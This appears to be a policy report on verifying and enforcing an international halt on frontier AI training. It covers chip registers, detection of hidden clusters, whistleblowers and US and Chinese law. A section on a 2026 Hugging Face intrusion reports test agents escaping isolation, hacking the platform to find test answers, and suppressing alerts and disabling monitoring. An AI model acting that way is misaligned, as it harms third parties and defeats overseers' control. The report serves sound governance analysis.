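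The boundary of the ban would often be unclear. A team that found a cheaper way to train a medical model might discover that the method worked equally well for a chatbot. The draft lets researchers report accidental discoveries securely and ask for a ruling, but the technical body could later change the boundary. Many scientists would probably avoid even permitted research near the boundary.

Scher expects prison sentences, stigma and the loss of investment to cut frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative. If progress slowed in the same proportion, a year of progress at the current rate would take ten to a hundred years, and the limits on training could last for decades. If the rate of progress only halved, the limits would last about twice as long as they would without a ban on research. The case for a long halt therefore depends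 heavily on how many researchers would obey the ban.

### Registering the chips

Each state would have 120 days to find all the larger clusters on its territory and move them into declared facilities. Its register would list the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. The government would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before anyone moved AI chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction, because someone might otherwise repair them.

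Owners would not lose their chips. A large data centre could stay where it was, with inspectors and monitoring equipment on site. The owner of a small cluster might have to move the chips to a shared facility and use them remotely, much as cloud customers already do.

Scher and Thiergart recommend prioritising chip tracking over searches for secret data centres, although they would do some of both. Nearly all AI chips come from a few factories, whereas better distributed training could let many small sites act as one large data centre.

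An appendix to the MIRI draft gives a more detailed timetable, in which the authorities start with the largest clusters:

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | When the authorities should have it under monitoring | Time it needs to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

At each of these sizes, the authorities would gain control shortly before the cluster could finish a forbidden run, but at sizes between those listed, this margin disappears. A hidden cluster of 50 chips would need about 234 days to finish one, while the authorities might take two years to find it. A two-year search would also far exceed the 120-day deadline in the main text. States could perhaps meet that deadline for every owner who came forward, but Scher and colleagues do not seem to expect police to find all the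 others in time.

### Finding hidden clusters

Scher and colleagues rate eleven ways of finding chips, first for a government searching its own country and then for foreigners checking on that search. They based the ratings on their own judgment, not on trials. "All sizes" means clusters from 16 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

| Method | For domestic authorities | For foreign verifiers |
|---|---|---|
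| Compulsory reporting | Very useful at all sizes | Very useful at all sizes |
| Sales and supply records | Very useful from 1,000, somewhat below | Very useful at all sizes |
| Inspections | Very useful from 100, somewhat at 16 | Very useful from 100, somewhat at 16 |
| Interviews and informants | Very useful from 100, somewhat at 16 | Somewhat useful at all sizes |
| Satellites and aircraft | Very useful from 10,000, somewhat at 1,000 | Very useful from 10,000, somewhat at 1,000 |
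| Electricity monitoring | Somewhat useful from 10,000 | Very useful from 10,000 |
| Black-market monitoring | Very useful up to 100, somewhat at 1,000 | Very useful up to 10,000 |
| Sting operations | Very useful up to 100 | Not useful |
| Payment and storage offers | Very useful up to 100, somewhat at 1,000 | Somewhat useful at all sizes |
| Location tracking by chip software | Somewhat useful up to 100 | Somewhat useful up to 100 |
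| Whistleblowers | Somewhat useful at all sizes | Very useful at all sizes |

Police would be better placed than foreign agents to find small clusters. They could compare the register with distributors' sales records and ask a company that had bought 400 chips why it had registered only 200. Officers could also pose as buyers or sellers of unregistered chips, which foreign agents could hardly do without violating the country's sovereignty. Some owners might declare their chips in return for payment or cheap electricity, leaving police with fewer cases to investigate.

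Sales records would narrow the search but could not complete it. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's finding that researchers could link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them, but Epoch AI had identified the specific buildings for only 15% of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could probably trace many of the rest, but still expect about a million chips to be missing from the records. One per cent of those would be enough for a cluster of 10,000. Smuggling makes tracing harder, since a chip that has changed hands several times may have no accurate sales record.

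Foreign verifiers can find large clusters by satellite without permission. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 MW of heat, which usually requires cooling equipment that is unusually large for the building's size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks much like that of a hospital or hotel. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program by Joshua Clymer that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The sample was small, but the result fits this difference in cooling equipment.

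Electricity records have similar limits. A data centre uses a lot of power day and night, but so do aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines, and American officials have identified 137 such mines in the United States. Scher and colleagues would send inspectors to sites with unusually high consumption. They consider the records especially useful to other countries because governments can share them more easily than most intelligence. A cluster of only 100 chips would not stand out in the records, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power.

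Even large sites could be hard to detect if they were deliberately concealed. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could not fully rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They warn that their 10,000-chip figure for ordinary detection comes from one study of public information. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

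The limit is 16 chips, but satellites can detect only clusters of roughly 10,000 or more. To find clusters between those sizes, foreigners would rely largely on records and witnesses in the country they were checking. This could work well if the government was honest and a private company was hiding the chips. But a government that wanted to cheat could leave its own clusters off the register and falsify the sales records it showed to foreigners. Scher and colleagues' high ratings for these two methods as foreign checks therefore look generous. Records from chip factories and distributors abroad would be better evidence, because the suspected government would not control them.

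The search might become easier with time. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, nobody could add to the hidden stock. Also, most AI chips are useful for only a few years. But a cluster of 1,000 chips could complete a forbidden run in only weeks, so the first years of an agreement would be the most dangerous.

### Protecting whistleblowers

A secret project may need researchers, electricians, suppliers and guards, any of whom could report it. The MIRI draft would protect employees, contractors, officials and others who reported a violation in good faith, as well as their families. States could not dismiss, prosecute or threaten them, or let their employers do so, and confidentiality agreements could not be used to silence them. The coalition would run anonymous reporting channels, and member states would offer asylum and help whistleblowers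 travel safely.

The asylum clause goes further than nuclear safeguards. Under the draft, a government that retaliated against an informant would break the agreement. Scher and colleagues note that neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the IAEA's safeguards protect informants from retaliation by their own governments.

The draft does not promise whistleblowers rewards, partly because governments might see these as payments to citizens for betraying their country. Scher's later paper is more favourable to rewards. It cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Rewards would probably be most useful against private companies. An engineer in a secret state laboratory would worry more about prison and about what might happen to relatives who could not leave.

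Both governments would find these provisions hard to accept. The United States would have to let people report a classified American project to a body it runs jointly with China, and China would have to allow the same for its own projects. Either could sign and then treat a report as espionage. Still, fear of informants might force a secret project to employ fewer people, which would slow it down.

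### Checking chips in known facilities

The same chips can do both training and inference, so finding a data centre would not show whether its operator was following the rules. The draft therefore calls for inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and records of each computing job. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the jobs to check the records. If the inspectors could not get enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

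One practical check is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Chips usually have to exchange large amounts of data during training about how to adjust the model, but during inference they mostly send out text, which is very little data. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but a slow connection to everything else. Such a group could serve customers but would be of little use in a large training run. They think engineers could build this with small changes to existing equipment, although inspectors would need access to the building.

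Rerunning jobs is harder to arrange. The inspectors would need a data centre that both governments trusted, since the operator would be handing over valuable code and the inspectors would need to know that nobody had tampered with the results.

Devices attached to the chips could eventually do some of this work. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip, record samples of its memory and control its connections to other chips. Its casing would destroy the chip if anyone tried to open it. In 2024 they thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on such mechanisms and expected good solutions to take another two to five years. An agreement that started before these devices were ready would depend more on inspectors.

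Researchers tested or proposed cheaper methods in 2026. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a power meter outside the chips could detect training hidden among declared inference jobs. The method works on synchronous training, in which the chips calculate and exchange results in step. Its statistical test can run continuously without producing more false alarms over time, and it detected most of the hidden runs within a day. This is encouraging because Scher and Thiergart had expected power measurements to be a weak check against a determined state. But an inspector must first know where to put the meter, and training that is not synchronous might leave less of a pattern.

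*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a whole cluster and the outside world. This would give both governments evidence of what the cluster had done, without requiring either to trust the other's processors. They would still have to analyse this evidence to decide whether the work was lawful.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare the methods in eight proposals, including two detailed studies from 2025. One, a RAND-affiliated paper by Baker and colleagues, describes "six layers" of verification. The other is by Harack and colleagues for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Both studies propose using inspectors, cameras, devices on and outside the chips, and cryptographic proof of what a training run did. They also propose using satellites, aircraft, whistleblowers and interviews to find hidden sites.

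The two studies differ in some of their checks. Baker and colleagues propose rerunning declared jobs and intercepting communications. Harack and colleagues propose limiting the connections between chips, inspecting chip factories and monitoring electricity use. Neither study sets a limit on the size of training runs. Of the eight proposals, only the MIRI draft would gather chips into monitored facilities. The other seven would therefore disturb chip owners less but give inspectors more places to visit.

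Koopmanschap and Barten also find that the proposals as a whole focus more on monitoring known chips than on finding hidden ones. This is understandable, since engineers can test a meter or a camera in a laboratory but have no realistic way to rehearse a search of China or the United States. Progress on monitoring could therefore make an agreement look more verifiable than it is.

### Finding secret research

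Much AI research needs too little hardware for outsiders to detect. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett of the new methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these methods with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. A group with so little hardware would not even have to register its chips.

Researchers who want to advance the frontier find larger experiments harder to avoid, because many ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one. Scher therefore considers examining the code of training runs in monitored data centres especially valuable. A secret group might discover a better method on a few chips and then want to use it on a large cluster. If inspectors found an unfamiliar method in the code, they could ask where it came from. Inspections would not help if the group also had a large hidden cluster.

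The number of people to watch is fairly small. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. States could interview some of these people and keep track of where they work. Scher and colleagues accept that a few researchers with a new idea and ordinary computers could still escape notice.

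Scher lists 28 methods for enforcing a research ban. For secret projects, he expects whistleblowers and traditional intelligence work to be the most effective. Police could also run stings offering researchers illegal work, or search offices and computers for notes, since research is hard to do without writing things down. To prevent a government from protecting its own researchers, he suggests warrants from an international judge appointed with the host country's consent. He also mentions lie detectors but notes that scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening.

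AI companies that continued to run existing models would face closer supervision. Auditors could work on site full-time, as federal inspectors have done at American nuclear power plants since 1978. Software could scan the companies' code for signs of forbidden research and show inspectors only the suspicious parts. That would protect trade secrets, but inspectors would have to make sure that the software scanned all the code and that nobody could get forbidden research past it.

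Such powers would be easy to abuse. Scher warns that governments could use them for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. For example, a government that already keeps lists of scientists it considers troublesome would be able to cite the international agreement as a reason to question them.

### When AI systems do the research

The MIRI draft relies on an assumption from August 2025, when Scher and colleagues wrote that existing AI systems did not obviously seem capable enough to bring ASI much closer just by running. They could therefore focus on stopping new training and let people keep using old models.

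That assumption looked less safe by 2026. Scher wrote in June that frontier companies were working to automate their own engineers and researchers, although people remained important. He expected this to change substantially within several years, with AI systems probably doing a large share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement took effect. This forecast comes from a supporter of a halt, but the 1,200 AI company employees who called in July for ways to pace "automated AI development" evidently thought such automation was close enough to prepare for.

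If AI systems could do the research alone, several of the best detection methods would lose much of their value. Inspectors could not find a project by tracking a few thousand specialists if it employed none of them, and they would have fewer people to interview and fewer potential whistleblowers. A secret project would need chips and a copy of a capable model, and it could run many copies of the model at once.

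The limit of 16 H100-equivalents would also offer less protection, because inference takes far fewer chips than training. Some clusters below the limit could run quite capable models without being registered. The draft mentions lowering the limit to eight, but this would add many small owners to the register, and the authorities already expect the most trouble with small owners.

In known data centres, operators could use software to check users' requests and the models' outputs. AI companies already screen for requests about biological weapons this way, and Scher thinks they could add AI research without much difficulty. Proving to a foreign government that the software checked every use would be much harder, and users might disguise their requests. Chips could also be locked so that they run only approved models, but Scher notes that similar locks on films and music have a poor record.

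An AI system can work under constant supervision without the legal and moral objections that a human researcher could raise. Its users would still have privacy interests, since inspectors might see a company's plans or a patient's medical questions.

Governments could also try to prevent companies from building models that are good at AI research. Scher suggests, for example, limiting computer code to 5% of a new model's training data and requiring the model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. These rules would not cover models that already exist. Companies would have to protect those models' weights from theft, but Scher doubts that corporate security could stop a well-resourced state. Models whose weights are already public can't be protected this way.

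The timing of an agreement could matter as much as its limits. Scher and colleagues argue that once developers have trained a model that can substantially automate AI development, governments must control inference as well as training. Police would then need to know which models each sizeable cluster was running and what users were asking them to do, even if nobody was training anything.

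## What could police and prosecutors do under present law?

Neither the United States nor China makes it a crime to train an AI model above a certain size. American prosecutors can charge people who export chips without a licence, break into computers or commit fraud, and state attorneys general can sue companies over careless or misleading conduct. Chinese officials have more ways to stop a company, although their published AI rules mostly concern services for the public. In either country, a developer who trained a huge model in private and harmed nobody with it would probably have committed no offence.

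### Federal crimes

The federal government came closest to supervising AI training in October 2023, when President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute under which a person who wilfully withholds required information can be imprisoned for up to a year. The order did not require companies to get permission for their runs, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

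Several other laws cover conduct that might accompany an unauthorised run:

| Law | Agencies | Conduct | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act | Commerce and Justice Departments | Exporting controlled chips or technology without a licence | 20 years and $1 million per violation |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Treasury, Commerce and Justice Departments | Breaking sanctions and similar emergency orders | 20 years and $1 million per violation |
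| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | FBI, Secret Service and Justice Department | Breaking into or damaging computers | 10 years for a first offence of intentional damage, or life if it causes a death |
| Wire fraud statute | FBI and Justice Department | Fraud by electronic communication | 20 years, or 30 if it affects a bank |

Prosecutors have used export controls against chip smugglers, but these controls apply when goods or technology go to foreigners. An American company that buys 100,000 chips and uses them at home needs no export licence, whatever it trains. Federal law comes closest to making a training run unlawful in guidance that the Commerce Department issued in May 2025. Under that guidance, a cloud company may need a licence for a training run of any size if the customer has its headquarters in China and the company knows that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons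 of mass destruction.

The emergency powers act has a similar gap. The president must first declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, and can then block dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. He could probably freeze a Chinese-owned data centre in Texas, but would have much more trouble stopping an American company that used its own money and chips. The act also exempts "informational materials", and a developer would argue that this covers published weights. Courts may also read the president's powers narrowly. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the act does not authorise tariffs.

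Computer-crime law concerns what people do to other people's machines. In an executive order published in June 2026, Trump told the attorney general to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers, including people who use AI agents to gain unlawful access to data. The order created no new offence, since only Congress can do that.

### Evaluations and promises

Trump's June order also set up tests of frontier models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, uses classified benchmarks to decide whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. If the NSA found a model alarming, it could warn the developer, but the order gives it no power to delay the model's release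 or stop its training.

Lennett (2026) recalls in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that some officials had talked of a stricter system, which they compared to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new medicines. In May, Trump was about to sign a draft that was nearly identical to the final order and ruled out compulsory licensing. He cancelled the ceremony after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks campaigned against the draft overnight.

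On 29 September, executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that they agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to ensure that their systems do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The accord appears to have no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* adds that they will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by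 the same date.

A voluntary promise can have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, so it might bring a case against a company that advertised its compliance with the accord while secretly ignoring it. The case would be about misleading people, so a company could avoid the risk by promising less.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads this group of officials alongside others including the FTC's chairman. It has 120 days to recommend what the government should do about AI. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) says it is also expected to examine how companies report AI-related hacks and how the government could respond better with its existing powers. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found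 nothing in the published material that gives the group a role in enforcing the accord.

The Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force matters more to prosecutors. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the task force organises the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI, has members from the FBI, and can ask federal prosecutors to notify it before they seek charges. A prosecutor in San Francisco who wanted to charge a leading AI company might therefore have to tell senior officials in Washington first. The task force is also supposed to protect American leadership in AI, which could make it keener to pursue thieves and foreign agents than to pursue leading AI companies.

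### State laws and federal bills

Three states have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident. Its fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In Illinois, SB 315 will require independent audits from 2028.

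Officials will learn more about frontier models under these laws, but none of the laws caps training. The California and New York fines are civil penalties, so nobody would go to prison. California's threshold is 100 times the level at which the MIRI draft would ban new training, so developers would not have to tell state officials about many of the runs that the draft would forbid.

Federal lawyers may try to remove even these duties. In the Department of Justice memorandum *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (January 2026), the attorney general created a group to challenge state AI laws. The group argues, among other things, that the states are unconstitutionally regulating interstate commerce, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. The newer Super Intelligence Task Force has taken over this work, so the same officials coordinate federal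 prosecutions involving AI and federal lawsuits against the states that regulate it.

Some members of Congress want stronger rules. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers submit models trained with more than 10^26 operations to the Energy Department for evaluation before deployment. A company that deployed one without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. This would come close to licensing, but it would apply at release, when the weights already exist. The bill from Sanders and Casar to ban ASI would apply earlier, but prosecutors would need a definition of ASI that they could apply to a model still in training. Neither bill has become law.

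### The Hugging Face intrusion

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 gave the authorities a chance to use these laws against a leading laboratory. OpenAI was testing experimental models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. About 700 agents escaped to the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The attack lasted about two and a half days and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had opened five customer datasets, apparently while looking for the answers to the test.

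OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later, though there had been earlier signs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that an independent researcher in Germany found the agents had hijacked two user accounts and begun probing the platform by 13 May.

Officials responded mainly with inquiries and civil law. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls had violated consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). Hawley opened a Senate inquiry in September and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). A separate lawsuit, which OpenAI says has no merit, asks a court to stop the company's AI agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI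 lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of unfair competition, for allegedly misleading the public about its safeguards, and of creating a public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes protections from models during testing, and that it answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes an OpenAI spokesman's reply that the lawsuit singled out one company for a problem "identified by every major AI lab". No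 court has ruled on the claims.

Bonta did not sue directly under SB 53, perhaps because of how the law defines a critical safety incident. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, but the intrusion physically hurt nobody. A model deceiving its developer can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which OpenAI could dispute.

No prosecutor appears to have brought criminal charges over the intrusion. The main obstacle is probably proving intent. Computer-crime law punishes people who intentionally gain access without permission, so even serious carelessness is not enough, and OpenAI's engineers meant the agents to stay inside the test environment. In 1988 Robert Morris, a student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and crashed thousands of computers. He said he had not wanted to damage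 them. An appeal court upheld his conviction because he had intended the program to enter other people's computers, and the law at that time did not require intent to damage them. Prosecutors would have difficulty proving that OpenAI intended its agents to enter other people's computers, unless they found that somebody knew the agents were outside the test environment and let them continue.

The civil penalties look small beside the alleged conduct. Bonta wants $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by the two OpenAI defendants, the total would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement or every customer who saw one. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the conduct. An injunction would be the most useful remedy for safety. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance'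 Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains the state's argument that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. A judge who agreed could order OpenAI to change how it trains and tests its models, and could punish disobedience as contempt of court.

That is the closest American officials have come to controlling how a frontier developer does its work. But the state filed its case four months after the attack. In that time, even 1,000 H100s could have finished a training run that the MIRI draft would forbid. There may also be less evidence by then. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) mentions that OpenAI itself found that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

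### How a treaty would become American law

A president cannot create an enforceable ban just by signing an agreement with China. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court considered the case of José Medellín, a Mexican on death row who had not been told of his treaty right to contact his consulate. The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States must review his case and those of 50 other Mexicans, and President George W. Bush had told state courts to comply. The Supreme Court held that the international court's ruling bound the United States internationally but did not bind Texas courts, because Congress had passed no law to carry it out. It also held that the president could not make the ruling binding on Texas by himself, and Texas executed Medellín that August.

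Likewise, even if the Senate approved an AI agreement by a two-thirds vote, both houses of Congress would have to pass an ordinary statute before prosecutors could enforce it.

*Bond v. United States* (2014) concerned how far such a statute reaches. Carol Anne Bond spread toxic chemicals on the door handle, car and mailbox of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband. The woman suffered a minor burn to her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the 1998 law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. All nine justices agreed to overturn her conviction. Most of them reasoned that Congress would have said so clearly if it had wanted a law against chemical warfare to cover a local assault. They left in place a 1920 decision that lets Congress pass laws to implement treaties even where it would otherwise lack the power.

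Bond's case should be less of a problem for an AI law than it might seem, because large training runs use chips, electricity and money from many states, so Congress could also rely on its power over interstate commerce. But a vague reference to the treaty might not be enough to convict a student who had improved a small model at home. Congress would have to state that it meant to cover such people.

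If the coalition's technical body later lowered the training limit, an American regulator would probably have to issue its own rule before prosecutors could use the new limit. In 2006 a federal appeal court held that American courts could not enforce, as law, decisions that members of the Montreal Protocol had taken after the United States ratified it.

### Speech, searches and vague offences

The First Amendment would be a bigger obstacle to a ban on research than to a limit on training. Training uses machines, so Congress could defend a limit on it as a rule about dangerous equipment that applies whatever text the model produces. Developers would reply that models are made of code and that federal appeals courts have treated code as speech. But the same courts have allowed restrictions on what code does, so the limit would have a reasonable chance of surviving. The MIRI draft would also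 ban publishing or teaching certain methods, which is much closer to censorship.

The US government might act as it did in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), when it relied on the "born secret" rule in the Atomic Energy Act to ask a federal judge in Wisconsin to block a magazine article. The journalist Howard Morland had worked out roughly how a hydrogen bomb functions from public documents, interviews and visits to factories, and The Progressive, a small political magazine, planned to publish his account.

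The judge disliked the request but granted it in March. He thought that publication could cause grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm to the country. He reasoned that he could later correct the mistake of wrongly silencing the magazine, but that wrongly allowing publication might contribute to a nuclear war. The magazine appealed. In September, while the appeal court was still considering the case, a newspaper in Madison published a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped its case the next day, and Morland's article appeared in November. No higher court decided whether the order had been constitutional.

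The government kept one article out of print for about six months. It would have a weaker case against most AI papers. A method that makes training 20% cheaper might matter a great deal once ten similar papers had appeared, but a judge could hardly find that publishing this one would cause immediate and irreparable harm. A researcher could also put the paper online before any official had read it. Prosecutors might do better to charge people for forbidden experiments and not try to block publications, though that would let useful methods spread.

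The Fourth Amendment would also generally require police to get a warrant to search a data centre, and for that they need good reason to believe that they will find evidence of a crime. Inspectors can visit some closely regulated businesses without a warrant, but data centres are not among the four kinds that the Supreme Court said in 2015 it had recognised, which were liquor sellers, gun dealers, mines and car junkyards. Congress could require owners to accept inspections as a condition of a licence, and courts might allow it. The 1998 chemical weapons law is more cautious and requires officials to seek a warrant from a judge if an owner refuses to admit the international inspectors.

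Due process also requires a criminal law to be clear about what it forbids. A ban on "training above 10^24 FLOP" easily meets this requirement, but a ban on "research that advances toward superintelligence" might not, because honest experts could disagree about whether a given experiment did so. The draft's procedure for advance rulings would help if people could rely on the rulings.

### Chinese law and agencies

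Chinese developers need official approval before they offer a chatbot to the public. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which controls online content, data and algorithms. Under rules in force since August 2023, a provider whose service could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its model. Officials check the training data and ask the model test questions, many about politically sensitive subjects. The rules do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in China, so a laboratory can train a model before registering it.

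Since January 2026, China's amended Cybersecurity Law has covered AI directly. A new article commits the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure, monitor risks and strengthen supervision, but it does not limit training. The amendments also raised the maximum fine for the most serious breaches of network security duties to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), and officials can close a business or revoke its licence.

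China's Ministry of Public Security runs the ordinary police and investigates hacking. Police could also try to use the crime of illegal business operations, which covers trading without a required licence and can bring more than five years in prison. This charge would work better against a company selling an unregistered service than against one that had only trained a model. The procuratorate approves arrests and prosecutes cases.

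China's Ministry of State Security is both an intelligence service and a police force, and deals with espionage and state secrets. It could help find a Chinese company working secretly with foreigners. However, giving state secrets to foreigners can be punished with life imprisonment under Chinese law, so China would have to change the law, or at least make a clear exception, to protect whistleblowers as the MIRI draft requires.

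Chinese officials can do more than published law suggests. In November 2020 regulators summoned the founder of the financial company Ant Group and suspended its stock market listing two days before trading was due to start. In September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips, according to the Financial Times. Officials could probably stop a training run at a private company with a phone call. Because they can act informally, foreigners would find it hard to tell from published law whether China was keeping an agreement. An informal order leaves little for foreigners to inspect, and officials can withdraw it without announcing that they have done so.

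### The prosecution of He Jiankui

China has already punished a scientist for forbidden research. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the genes of human embryos to make them resistant to HIV and that twin girls had been born. A third child was born later. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment as reckless, partly because there were safer ways to protect the children from the virus.

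Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited implanting gene-edited embryos but set no criminal penalty. Prosecutors therefore charged He Jiankui and two colleagues with practising medicine illegally. The court also found that they had forged ethical review documents. In December 2019 it sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000). His colleagues received shorter sentences, one of them suspended. Since March 2021, a new article of the criminal law has made implanting edited embryos a crime, with up to seven years in prison for especially serious cases.

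The He Jiankui case suggests that Chinese prosecutors would find a charge to bring if the leadership wanted an AI developer punished. Detection may be harder. He recruited couples, worked with a hospital and used university connections, yet the authorities began investigating only after he had made the births public. Someone who trained a forbidden model for profit or power would have less reason to announce it.

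The punishment may still have deterred other scientists, since nobody is known to have repeated the experiment in China. But He's work affected three children, and another team would have needed its own patients and laboratory to repeat it. The weights of a forbidden model could be copied to thousands of computers before a court convicted its developer.

### What a new law would need

The MIRI draft would require states to punish banned research. Each national legislature would still have to write the offence, and for a limit on training it would have to settle at least six points:

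| Element | A possible rule |
|---|---|
| Offence | Carrying out, ordering or financing an unapproved run above the limit, or keeping an unregistered cluster |
| Intent | The defendant knew the approximate size of the run and knew that it lacked approval |
| Threshold | A number of FLOP and a method of counting, which the regulator can update by published rule |
| Power to stop a run | An emergency order to pause it and preserve the weights and logs |
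| Penalty | Prison for those responsible, fines in proportion to the value of the run, and loss of the chips and weights |
| Court review | A hearing within days, closed where necessary to protect secrets |

A law against unauthorised training runs should not require proof that the defendant wanted to build artificial superintelligence (ASI). The MIRI draft agreement presumes that any unapproved training run above the compute limit is an attempt to build ASI, but American courts do not let prosecutors prove a defendant's purpose by automatic presumption. Congress could avoid this problem by making the unapproved run itself a crime.

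Developers might split one large training run into several smaller ones that each stay below the limit. American banking law already punishes a similar trick. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and a customer who breaks up deposits to avoid the report can go to prison for up to five years, even if the money was earned legally. An AI law could treat deliberately divided runs the same way.

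The emergency power would have to work fast, because a large cluster could finish a forbidden run within days. There is a precedent in American foreign intelligence law, which lets the attorney general authorise wiretapping in an emergency and then apply to a judge within seven days. A pause would do limited damage, because developers regularly save copies of a model during training. A company that won its hearing could continue from the last copy and claim compensation for the delay.

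Fixed fines would mean little to a large company. At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100s would cost around $310 million, and California's maximum fine for one violation is about 0.3% of that. Having to delete the model would hurt more. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete face-recognition models it had built with customers' pictures without proper consent. Deletion works only if the authorities find every copy, so they would need to secure the weights before the company knew about the case.

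### The risk of abuse

Civil-liberties advocates have good reasons to distrust such powers. Officials could search laboratories, question scientists and halt a company's main project on short notice. A president could use these powers against a company whose owner had criticised him. In China, where courts answer to the Communist Party, a hearing within days would offer little protection.

The Justice Department's China Initiative shows how this can go wrong even with independent courts. It began in 2018 as a campaign against economic espionage, but many of its cases against academics were about undisclosed ties to Chinese institutions. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, a professor in Tennessee, in 2021. The next year, prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, a year after his arrest, and the department ended the initiative a month later. A ban on AI research would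 again direct investigators towards scientists, many of them Chinese or of Chinese descent, and the offence would be harder to define than a false statement on a grant form.

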